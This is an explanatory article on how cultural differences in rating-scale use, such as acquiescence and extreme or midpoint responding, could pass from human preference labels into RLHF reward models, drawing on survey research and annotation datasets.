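# Cultural response styles in human preference annotation and their effect on reward models

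## Rating scales, preference labels and reward models

In human preference annotation, people judge an AI system's answers so that developers can train the system on the judgments. Annotators may live in different countries, and survey researchers have long found that people in different countries use rating scales differently. Some readily agree with any statement in a questionnaire, some favour the end points of a scale and some keep to the middle. A response style is a habit of this kind, which shapes a person's answers regardless of the question.

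A response style could pass from annotators' labels into the reward model trained on them, and from there into a chatbot's behaviour. No published study appears to have traced a cultural response style through all of these steps. Survey researchers have measured response styles extensively, and the mathematics of reward models is exact, but part of the link between the two is still conjecture.

### From judgments to a trained model

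Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that made these judgments valuable, starts with a language model that can already answer questions. People compare or score the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model outputs one number, the reward. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard procedure to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022.

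The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a score. Developers use one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. The score is only a proxy for what people want. In the last step, the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including any quirks the reward model picked up from the labels.

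Some research on reward models uses no human annotators. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) follows the same three steps, but a much larger reward model supplies the labels. This is a sensible way to save effort when studying the later steps, but it can't show how annotators differ, because there is only one.

In commercial work, AI models now do part of the labelling too, largely because they cost less. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label at less than a cent. People still do some of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026) included human-preference data in a July summary of its Gemini training data. OpenAI's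 *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from vendors and experienced professionals but has no separate entry for preference labels. Google Cloud customers can also tune a Gemini model on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers (*About preference tuning for Gemini models*). Outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI labels in any leading model, but Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

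### Three ways to record a judgment

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who wants to raise the rent by a fifth. Answer A suggests checking the lease, looking up the local limit on increases and replying in writing with a counter-offer. Answer B remarks that rents are going up everywhere and suggests asking for a smaller increase. An annotator reads both and finds A more useful. Depending on the form on the screen, that one opinion could turn into any of these records:

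| Type of label | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | A gets 4, B gets 3 |
| Rating, 1 to 100 | A gets 74, B gets 55 |
| Pairwise label | A is better |
| Graded pairwise label | A is slightly better |

A rating is a score for one answer on an ordered scale. The points on the scale often have labels, such as "very poor" for 1 and "excellent" for 5. Some scales are longer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.

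A pairwise label records only which of two answers the annotator preferred. A graded pairwise label also records the strength of the preference. Some graded scales have five steps, with a tie in the middle. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight steps, which leaves no room for a tie, and then reduced the responses to A or B before training. A graded label can look just like a rating in a data file because both are single integers, but it compares two answers rather than rating one.

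Ratings can be converted into pairwise labels by treating the higher-scored answer as the winner, but pairwise labels can't be converted back into ratings, which was one of the reasons Kirk and colleagues gave for collecting ratings. The conversion still loses information, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record everything a reader notices, and two answers of different quality can easily get the same rating. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then marked one of the pair as slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose "equally good", because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. The two kinds of label agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the stated preference. Yet among pairs with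 equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one answer 45.5% of the time.

### What the reward model learns from each label

Pairwise labels need a rule that connects a choice between two answers to a score for each. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

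The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both answers have the same reward, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Training starts from rewards that are more or less arbitrary and adjusts them to make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the computer works out the log loss,

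loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and changes the reward model so that the average loss over the dataset falls. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, a label that prefers A costs 0.31 and a label that prefers B costs 1.31. Suppose that 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A. A little calculus shows that the average loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.73, which puts the gap at about 1. If 90 of them prefer A, the best gap is about 2.2. So the distance between two rewards comes from how often people agree, since a single pairwise label has no distance in it. (Real pairs rarely get more than a handful of labels. The reward model has to pool what it learns across similar answers.)

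Ratings allow something more direct. Developers can train the reward model to reproduce the number itself, with the squared-error loss

loss = (r(A) − rating of A)².

If several people rate the same answer, the reward with the lowest average loss is the mean of their ratings. If four annotators give 5, 5, 4 and 4, training moves the reward towards 4.5.

Neither ratings nor pairwise labels are clearly better for training reward models. Wang and colleagues compared the two on matched data, starting from the same language model each time, and tested the results on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. A Bradley–Terry model whose loss also used preference strength scored 92.7. Their best model, trained first on the ratings and then on the graded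 pairwise labels, scored 94.1. These differences are small enough that a developer could reasonably collect either kind of label, or both. When developers train on ratings, people's habits in using rating scales can directly affect the reward model.

Reward models are seldom trained on raw annotator labels. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators label each pair, kept the three labels closest to each other, and took the rounded average. They threw out the 10% of pairs where even those three labels were far apart, and the 22% where the average came to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of that rise was inevitable because the procedure discards labels that disagree. It also treats an unusual label as an error, whether the cause was carelessness or a different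 way of using the scale.

### A quality scale with thresholds

Psychologists separate what a rater thinks of an answer from how the rater uses the form by assuming a continuous scale of quality that nobody observes directly. Cut points called thresholds divide this scale into intervals, one for each option on the form, so a form with five options has four thresholds. The rater perceives the answer as lying somewhere on the scale and reports the option whose interval contains that point.

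In the earlier example of the two answers about the rent, three raters could all perceive A at 1.2 and B at −0.3. They would then agree on the quality of both answers and differ only in their thresholds.

| Rater | Thresholds | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Severe | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Closely spaced | −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 5 | 2 |

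Someone who saw only the ratings might wrongly conclude that the severe rater disliked both answers, or that the rater with closely spaced thresholds saw a far bigger difference between them. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with real ones.

Real people also waver, and the same answer may strike the same person as slightly better on Tuesday than on Monday. Statistical versions of the picture add this wobble and give a probability for each option. One of them, the graded-response model, dates from 1969. *AGORA* (2026) applies it to AI models that act as judges, though nothing in the formula depends on what kind of judge it is:

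P(rating is k or higher) = σ(αθ − β(k)).

Here θ is the quality of the answer, and α measures how closely the judge's ratings track quality. The threshold for rating k is at θ = β(k)/α, where the judge is as likely to report k or higher as to report something lower. Each judge has a separate α and set of β(k), so the thresholds can be anywhere on the quality line as long as they stay in order.

Rasch measurement, a school of psychometrics that prefers simple additive models, offers a stricter alternative. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits such a model to ratings of summaries, once for human raters and once for AI raters. The log-odds of a rater giving the next rating up rather than the current one equal the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, the dimension's difficulty (fluency might be easier to score well on than relevance, for example) and a step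 value that all raters in the group share. Each rater has a single severity value, and raising it by 1 raises all of that rater's thresholds by 1. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes severity the same way for hate speech labels, where a severe rater has higher thresholds and so needs a worse comment before calling it hateful.

A single severity number fully describes the severe rater in the table, but not the rater with closely spaced thresholds, who rates the good answer higher and the poor answer lower than the evenly spaced rater does. Describing that rater requires a model that lets threshold spacing vary from person to person, as the graded-response model does.

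Thresholds can also describe choices between two answers. A plain pairwise label has one threshold on the difference in quality between A and B, which the Bradley–Terry model sets at zero for everyone. Graded pairwise labels have more thresholds, since each annotator has to decide where "slightly better" stops and "better" starts.

### The assumption of shared thresholds

Neither loss function includes a variable for the rater. The squared-error loss treats every 4 alike, and the log loss treats every "A is better" alike, regardless of who gave it. Training this way assumes that all raters share the same thresholds, or at least that the differences between them average out. Kirk and colleagues concede that the slider ratings in their data are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

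Averaging helps if annotators' thresholds differ at random, because with enough annotators the severe and generous ones roughly cancel. It helps much less if thresholds differ by country, because adding annotators who share a habit doesn't remove it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. That may well hold for one fairly uniform workforce. But a response style common to most annotators from one country would be a bias in the strict sense, and the rule is no reason to expect that bias to be small.

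Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions RLHF makes about its labels: people have preferences about the answers, the task captures those preferences, and combining the labels recovers the truth when people disagree. Much of their evidence concerns annotators who contradict themselves. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Unusual thresholds are harder to catch by checking consistency, because a severe rater can give the same answer a 3 every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that one annotator may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Those two annotators are judging different qualities, whereas raters with different thresholds judge the same quality but divide the scale at different points. Both kinds of disagreement look much the same in a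 column of ratings.

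## What a response style is and how it differs from an opinion

Survey researchers have argued for more than sixty years about how to separate what people think from how they fill in a form. Most of their evidence comes from questionnaires in which people rate their agreement with a list of statements. In their review of this work, *Response Styles in Survey Research*, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas use "response style" only for systematic tendencies across a range of questions, which excludes one-off errors such as a misclick.

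Researchers mostly study four response styles. Acquiescence means agreeing, or choosing the positive side, regardless of content, and disacquiescence means disagreeing regardless of content. Extreme responding means favouring the end points of the scale, and midpoint responding means favouring the middle. The simplest index for each style is the share of a person's answers that fall on the options it favours. Suppose someone answers ten statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 5, 4, 4, 5, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 1. Their index is 0.7 for acquiescence, 0.2 for disacquiescence, 0.4 for extreme responding and 0.1 for midpoint responding.

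| Style | Answers that count | Index for this person |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | 4 and 5 | 0.7 |
| Disacquiescence | 1 and 2 | 0.2 |
| Extreme responding | 1 and 5 | 0.4 |
| Midpoint responding | 3 | 0.1 |

Researchers often subtract disacquiescence from acquiescence to get net acquiescence, which is 0.5 here.

### Choosing the statements

These shares measure style only if real opinions are unlikely to produce the same answers. If all ten statements praised family life, a devoted parent might agree with every one and score 1.0 for acquiescence without any habit of agreeing. A good set therefore covers many unrelated subjects. *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* measured extreme responding with 16 unrelated statements, including "I am a homebody" and "I eat more than I should". It counted how often each participant chose either end of a six-point scale.

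Another option for acquiescence is to balance positive and negative wording. *Clusters of cultures* (van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen, 2016) used European survey questions about gender roles. One statement was that a working mother can be as close to her children as any other mother, and another was that a small child is likely to suffer if its mother works. A person who agrees with both may well be agreeing out of habit. If every statement supported the same view, researchers couldn't distinguish that person from someone who sincerely held it.

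Balanced wording has its own problems. Good reversed statements are hard to write, and people sometimes misread them. People can also sincerely agree with two statements that look contradictory to a researcher, such as that a job is the best way for a woman to be independent and that most women would rather have a home and children. van Vlimmeren and colleagues found that some of these statements had different, even opposite, meanings in different countries. Balancing also doesn't help measure extreme responding. Anyone with strong views on working mothers will give one statement a 5 and its opposite a 1, and will look like an extreme responder. Only asking about a range of unrelated subjects helps with that.

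Ratings of AI output seldom meet either condition, because every item is much the same question. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) used the mean of each participant's 36 ratings as an acquiescence index and the share of 1s and 5s as an extreme-responding index. This method needs no extra questions, but a participant who really responded strongly to the music would also score as acquiescent.

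De Beuckelaer, Weijters and Rutten (2010) used Dutch survey data to compare response-style indices from an ad hoc set of questions with indices from statements chosen for the purpose. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, the two methods gave the same overall level of acquiescence, but their acquiescence scores correlated only weakly or very weakly. For extreme responding, the correlation was moderate to strong. An extreme-responding index from ordinary ratings is therefore probably somewhat useful, but an acquiescence index from the same ratings could easily pick out the wrong people.

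### The same styles as thresholds

In the threshold picture, each style divides the quality scale differently. An acquiescent rater's thresholds are all lower by the same amount, so τ becomes τ − a for some positive a. An extreme responder's thresholds lie closer to the centre, so τ becomes sτ, with s between 0 and 1. A midpoint responder has a wider interval for the middle option. *Modelling Ordinal Responses with Uncertainty* (2016) describes statistical models of this kind, in which a random component narrows or widens the gaps between thresholds.

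The table shows the two earlier answers about the rent increase, A (1.2 on the quality scale) and B (−0.3), and a worse answer, C (−1.2). All five raters perceive each answer's quality the same way.

| Rater's style | Thresholds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Acquiescence | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disacquiescence | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
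| Extreme responding | −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Midpoint responding | −1.8, −1.3, 1.3, 1.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Extreme and midpoint responding are not quite opposites, because the same rater can do both. A rater whose thresholds between the five scale points are −0.6, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would mostly answer 1, 3 or 5 and hardly ever 2 or 4.

The label "none" in the first row is a convention. *How Extreme Is It Anyways?* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2026) points out that extreme responding has no natural neutral point, so researchers can detect it only as a difference between people. If everyone's thresholds were at ±0.2 and ±0.6, those thresholds would count as normal.

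### Severity, good impressions and carelessness

The disacquiescent rater in the table has the same thresholds as the severe rater from the earlier example, so the two habits are indistinguishable on a form that asks only how good an answer is. They differ when the question is negative. If asked whether a mediocre answer is misleading, a severe rater will tend to agree, because agreeing is the harsher judgment, while a disacquiescent rater will tend to disagree.

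Most research on acquiescence concerns agreement with statements. It's reasonable to guess that people who readily agree with statements also give high marks to a chatbot's answers, but this doesn't follow from that research. Extreme and midpoint responding carry over more naturally to AI annotation, since survey and annotation forms both have scales with ends and a middle.

Social desirability is a wish to make a good impression, and unlike a response style, it depends on content. The study of judgments from faces measured it separately, using eight statements about good and bad conduct. Participants scored highly if they strongly claimed virtues, such as never covering up mistakes, and strongly denied faults, such as speaking badly of a friend. An acquiescent person would tend to agree with both kinds of statement, admitting the faults as well as claiming the virtues. In annotation, someone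 with a social desirability bias might prefer a cautious answer because the company seems to want caution.

Careless answering has no fixed pattern. *Hidden Markov Models for Longitudinal Rating Data with Dynamic Response Styles* (2021) treats it as a style in which people choose options at random, but a bored annotator can also give every item a 5.

Having no opinion is harder to separate from a response style because the two often occur together. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, recalls that psychologists first thought of acquiescence as a tendency to agree with statements that people didn't know how to answer. On this account, people answer from habit when they have no opinion to report. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite an experiment in which acquiescence rose when people had more to keep in mind. If annotation works the same way, response styles should be strongest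 on long or technical answers that annotators can't easily judge, but that is an extrapolation from questionnaires.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' labels into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A measurement artifact results from a failure in the measurement process, such as confusion about the task. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled.

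To see how the types might show up in practice, they searched the PRISM data for people who had rated the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They classified 25 of the 44 cases they found as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In a case classified as a non-attitude, one person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This was classified as a constructed preference because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. In a case classified as an artifact, one person gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the user's words.

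These proportions don't show how common each type is among ratings in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with large gaps. They also classified the cases by judgment, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. Some of the swings may have arisen because PRISM participants saw up to four models' answers together when they opened a conversation, so the same greeting could look better or worse depending on the answers beside it.

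Repeated ratings can reveal unstable answers but, as Ghafouri and colleagues stress, not stable differences in interpretation. Annotators who read "helpful" differently can each pass every consistency check, and so can anyone with a steady response style, such as the midpoint responder in the table.

Scale use could also affect the measure of consistency. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with more permissive judgments. That may be right, but part of the association could come from the ceiling of the scale, because an annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room for a 15-point gap between two similar prompts.

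### The reference-group effect

People may also use a scale differently because they are making different comparisons. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect and explain it with height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches may feel rather tall in a country where the average man is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 may feel rather short where the average is 6 feet. If both rate their height from "very short" to "very tall", the shorter man could well give the higher rating. Neither man habitually favours particular options, and both are right by local standards.

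Heine and colleagues tested the idea on the claim that North Americans see themselves as more independent than Japanese people do, and as less connected to others. They recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone filled in the same questionnaire three times, once as written, once comparing themselves with most Japanese people, and once comparing themselves with most North Americans. The original version gave only weak support for the expected pattern. The pattern was strong when participants compared themselves with people from the other country, and it reversed when they compared themselves with people from their own.

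Because the same people answered all three versions, a fixed response style can't explain the change. Stereotypes might, though, since participants had to imagine a typical Japanese or North American person. Heine and colleagues therefore pooled their earlier surveys, which had mentioned no comparison group. Within Canada, people of European descent scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than people of Asian descent, but Canadians scored higher than Japanese participants on both. Heine and colleagues attribute this last result to different reference groups. A greater readiness to agree among the Canadians would also raise both scores, so the experiment with three versions is better evidence that reference groups affect answers.

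Two later papers reach different conclusions about the reference-group effect. The experiments in *How Are Personality Judgments Made?* support the idea that people rate themselves relative to others, and the results were the same with a seven-point scale as with a choice between two options. The effect can thus persist in a format that has no middle options for extreme responders to avoid. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes the effect with three large international datasets. If people judged their social and economic status only against their neighbours, average self-ratings should be unrelated to national wealth, yet people in richer countries consistently rated themselves higher. This is good evidence against the idea that people use only local standards, but weaker evidence against the partial effect that Heine and colleagues proposed.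 People may also know more about their country's wealth than about how independent its inhabitants are.

Preference annotators rate a chatbot's answer rather than themselves, but they could still judge it by local standards. Someone used to chatbots that write clumsy Swahili might give a merely competent Swahili answer a 5. That would look like generosity, but it should fade when the same person rates English answers, whereas a general response style should show up in both languages.

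### A rater who gives every answer 5

An annotator who gives 5 to every answer in a batch might be delighted, agreeable, lenient or not paying attention, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. Collecting the same ratings again a month later wouldn't help, because the annotator could easily give 5 again in all four cases.

Two extra questions would help a good deal. One is to slip in a plainly bad answer, such as one that only repeats the user's question. The other is to show a sound answer and ask how far the annotator agrees that it is misleading. If only one explanation were at work, the likely results would be these:

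| Explanation | Rating of the plainly bad answer | Is the sound answer misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| Delighted | Low | Disagrees |
| Agreeable | Higher than most people give | Agrees more than most people do |
| Lenient | Higher than most people give | Disagrees |
| Inattentive | Probably another 5 | The reply has little to do with the answer |

Other annotators' ratings of the same batch would show whether the answers were simply excellent. Researchers could also make the annotator choose between two answers that both got a 5. If the annotator's choices usually match other people's, the annotator is reading the answers and noticing differences that the ratings don't record.

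In *Different Styles, Different Times*, Henninger and Plieninger (2020) use response times to study response styles as a psychological process, which they think researchers still know little about. Spending three seconds on a page of text suggests inattention, but spending the same time on a one-line answer tells us little.

### Are response styles errors?

In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer attacked the study of response styles in an article called "The great response-style myth". Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe it as rejecting the idea that personality affects response styles. *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005) calls Rorer and like-minded critics "isolated apologists" for questionnaires worded in one direction, and says many researchers used their articles as an excuse not to balance their questions.

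A reply in the same journal, *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, took a position between the two. It accepted that agreement bias was not a major factor in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used personality test, but argued that it was one in questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes, which used ambiguous statements and scored them all in one direction. This seems a sensible way to settle much of the dispute, since the amount of agreement bias depends on the questions.

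Later studies tested whether people's response styles last. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2008), in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, gave the same people two questionnaires a year apart, each with its own random selection of questions, so that a stable opinion on one subject could not produce the result. They found an important stable component in response styles, and demographics explained only a small part of it. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) used random sets of questions from a German panel study. On average, lasting differences between people accounted for 49% to 59% of the variation in response style at any one time, and the rest depended on the occasion.

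Differences in extreme responding also seem to be nearly universal. Schoenmakers and colleagues analysed 1,457 datasets from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-old students, each covering one set of questions in one country in one year. They compared a standard statistical model without extreme responding with six models that included it, and the standard model was never the best of the seven. The more complex models could have been compensating for some other flaw in the standard one, and schoolchildren filling in a form with nothing at stake may not resemble paid annotators. Even so, the result is strong evidence that response styles exist.

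A lasting response habit isn't necessarily an error. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues treat acquiescence as a form of cultural diversity that deserves study in its own right, and the eight-year study raises the possibility that response styles in general are traits of interest in themselves. Some end-point answers clearly carry information. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite research in which people gave more extreme answers when more involved in the topic.

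On the other hand, ignoring response styles can produce false findings. In one marketing study in the same review, the correlation between health consciousness and ethnocentrism, a preference for one's own group or country, fell from 0.28 to 0.02 after the researchers controlled for response styles.

Whether a response style counts as error depends partly on what the ratings are for. If a rating below 5 would be rude where an annotator lives, people there would correctly understand a 5 to mean that the answer was decent. A reward model trained on the ratings would still treat that 5 as equal to a 5 from someone who saves it for exceptional answers. Training can therefore go wrong even if no annotator has made a mistake. Correcting the ratings can also go wrong if it means treating every high rating as politeness, because that removes real enthusiasm too.

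## How response styles vary between countries

A common generalisation is that East Asians choose the middle of a rating scale and Americans choose the ends. One of its sources is *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995), a survey of 5,162 high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The students answered on 57 seven-point scales about school, friends, abilities and worries. The table gives the average number of times a student chose the midpoint and the end points, with standard deviations in brackets.

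| Students | Midpoint answers | End-point answers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17.0 (7.5) | 13.0 (9.7) |
| Taiwan | 15.0 (6.2) | 12.4 (8.2) |
| Canada | 12.7 (4.9) | 12.9 (7.4) |
| United States | 11.7 (5.5) | 15.0 (8.0) |

The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans. The Americans used the end points most, while the Canadians used them about as often as the two Asian groups. Chen and colleagues call all of these differences small. That is fair for the end points, where the Americans exceed the Japanese by two answers out of 57. But "small" is a less fair description of the midpoint gap between the same two groups, which is 5.3 answers, or nearly nine-tenths of a typical standard deviation within a country.

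To test whether response style had distorted the comparison of countries, the researchers merged the three points on each side of the scale, so that strong and mild answers counted the same. They then dropped the midpoint answers as well. Neither step much changed the differences between the four groups, which accounted for 20% of the variation on an average question before the merging, 22% after it and 20% once the midpoints were dropped. The comparison between Canada and the United States was less robust, and the number of questions with a significant difference fell by at least a third. Those two groups had answered similarly from the start, and response style can more easily hide a small real difference or produce a false one of similar size.

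The midpoint counts are hard to interpret, however, because the students were mostly describing themselves. On questions such as how good they were at mathematics, the midpoint was labelled "average", so students who thought they were average should have chosen it. The Japanese students may have chosen it out of habit, out of modesty, or because they correctly judged themselves to be average.

### Ratings of the same thirty people

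Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, avoided this problem by having everyone rate the same material. Their participants were 2,965 university students in 22 samples, three of them from China (Beijing, Changchun and Hong Kong). The students rated themselves on six aspects of conscientiousness, such as order and self-discipline, and then used the same five-point scales to rate 30 fictional people described in short vignettes. Each aspect had five vignettes, with characters ranging from very low to very high on that aspect. Translators changed the characters' names to suit each country and tried to keep everything else the same.

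Mõttus and colleagues calculated two indices for each student. The extreme-responding index is the share of non-midpoint answers that were end points, and the midpoint index is the share of all answers that were midpoints. A student who gave 16 end-point answers, 10 moderate ones and 4 midpoints would have an extreme-responding index of 16/26, or 0.62, and a midpoint index of 4/30, or 0.13.

They also checked that the first index measured a response habit by dividing the vignettes into two sets of 15 and comparing each student's answers across the sets. Students who often used one end of the scale in the first set used both ends more than other students in the second, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.59. If these students had merely thought well of people, they would have used only the favourable end more.

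| Sample | Extreme responding, mean (SD) | Midpoint responding, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.49 (0.21) | 0.14 |
| South Korea | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.14 |
| Germany | 0.58 (0.14) | 0.14 |
| Japan | 0.59 (0.20) | 0.13 |
| Australia | 0.64 (0.16) | 0.09 |
| Beijing | 0.64 (0.17) | 0.11 |
| United States | 0.67 (0.15) | 0.14 |
| Burkina Faso | 0.71 (0.20) | 0.12 |
| Changchun | 0.72 (0.18) | 0.14 |

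These nine samples include the lowest and highest of the 22 for extreme responding, and both are Chinese. Germany ranks next to Japan. The Japanese students chose the midpoint no more often than the Americans did, which suggests that the large difference in the 1995 survey depended largely on what the students were rating. The two studies also differ in age group and scale length, so the comparison is imperfect. After allowing for age and sex, differences between samples accounted for 8.2% of the variation in extreme responding and 5.7% of the variation in midpoint responding.

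Translation can't explain all of these differences, because the Hong Kong and Beijing students read the same Chinese text but averaged 0.49 and 0.64. The Changchun students read a separate translation, so the wording could explain part of the difference between them and the Beijing students. The three samples that read the English original had similar averages, with Australia at 0.64, the United States at 0.67 and South Africa at 0.68.

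People who rate the same vignette can still form different impressions of the characters in it. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* lists two assumptions behind the vignette method. The first is that all participants perceive a vignette as showing the same level of the trait. The second, that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to the characters, matters only when researchers use vignettes to adjust self-ratings. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, which covered older adults in eight African and Asian countries, found that the first assumption did not hold between countries for vignettes about mobility and cognition.

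Differing national standards of conscientiousness were probably less of a problem in Mõttus and colleagues' study. An earlier analysis of the same ratings, *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries*, looked for such standards and found little sign of them. A stricter standard would also push ratings of all the characters in one direction, whereas extreme responders' ratings moved towards both ends of the scale. This makes the study the best evidence that people in different countries use a scale differently when rating the same thing. Preference annotators have a fairly similar task when they rate a fixed set of chatbot answers, though a long answer is harder to judge than a three-line character sketch.

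Samples that used the end points more when rating the vignettes also used them more when students rated themselves, with a correlation of 0.71, and they reported more conscientiousness (0.70). Baumgartner and Steenkamp had described a likely reason for the higher scores in a 2001 study of marketing surveys. If most people answer on the upper side of the scale, as these students did, a preference for end points turns many 4s into 5s and few 2s into 1s, so the average rises. Mõttus and colleagues acknowledge that living among conscientious people might instead lead students to give extreme ratings. They find this less plausible because caution is part of conscientiousness, and they would expect cautious people to avoid extreme judgments.

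### Is a country's acquiescence the same in every survey?

The vignette study could not measure acquiescence, because its scales ran between two opposite descriptions and the students had no statement to agree with. Evidence on acquiescence has to come from ordinary questionnaires, where opinions are harder to separate from response habits.

The psychologist Peter Smith made the best-known attempt to measure acquiescence by nation in 2004, using seven published surveys that each covered at least 34 nations. He took a nation's average answer across unrelated questions as its level of acquiescence. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) reports that the estimates from different surveys correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7, despite different questions and respondents. The one exception was a survey whose questions were about how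 other people in the respondent's society behave. The correlations seem to be good evidence of a lasting national habit, but nations that really did care more about everything they were asked about would have produced the same result, because none of the seven surveys included reverse-worded questions.

Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, found a far weaker pattern than Smith did. They collected national averages from published studies of anxiety, self-esteem, fairness at work and other subjects, and added four existing indicators of acquiescence, including Smith's. If people in some countries tend to agree with statements regardless of content, those countries should score high on all of these measures, even ones as different as anxiety and self-esteem. The average correlation across the 18 measures was only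 0.096, though this was reliably above zero.

Part of the explanation may be that earlier indicators measured more than acquiescence. In nations where people rated a long list of values highly, for instance, workers also tended to feel a strong obligation to stay with their employers (a correlation of 0.70), and Fischer and colleagues suspect that both reflect motivation. But averages from hundreds of articles contain a lot of noise from mismatched samples and reporting errors, which weakens correlations. The true figure probably lies between the two. In either case, a nation's average on a single questionnaire is a poor measure of its acquiescence.

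Combining questionnaires makes a country's acquiescence score more reliable, but only gradually. Fischer and colleagues gave a country an overall score if they had at least three measures for it. By the usual formula for the reliability of an average, three measures that correlate at 0.096 give a reliability of only about 0.24, where 1 is a perfect measure. Combining all 18 measures would raise it to 0.66.

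Some national patterns recur. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2022) summarises Anne-Wil Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries, which found low acquiescence in northern and western Europe and higher acquiescence in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the most midpoint responding. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the middle, while those in India and Malaysia tended to avoid it.

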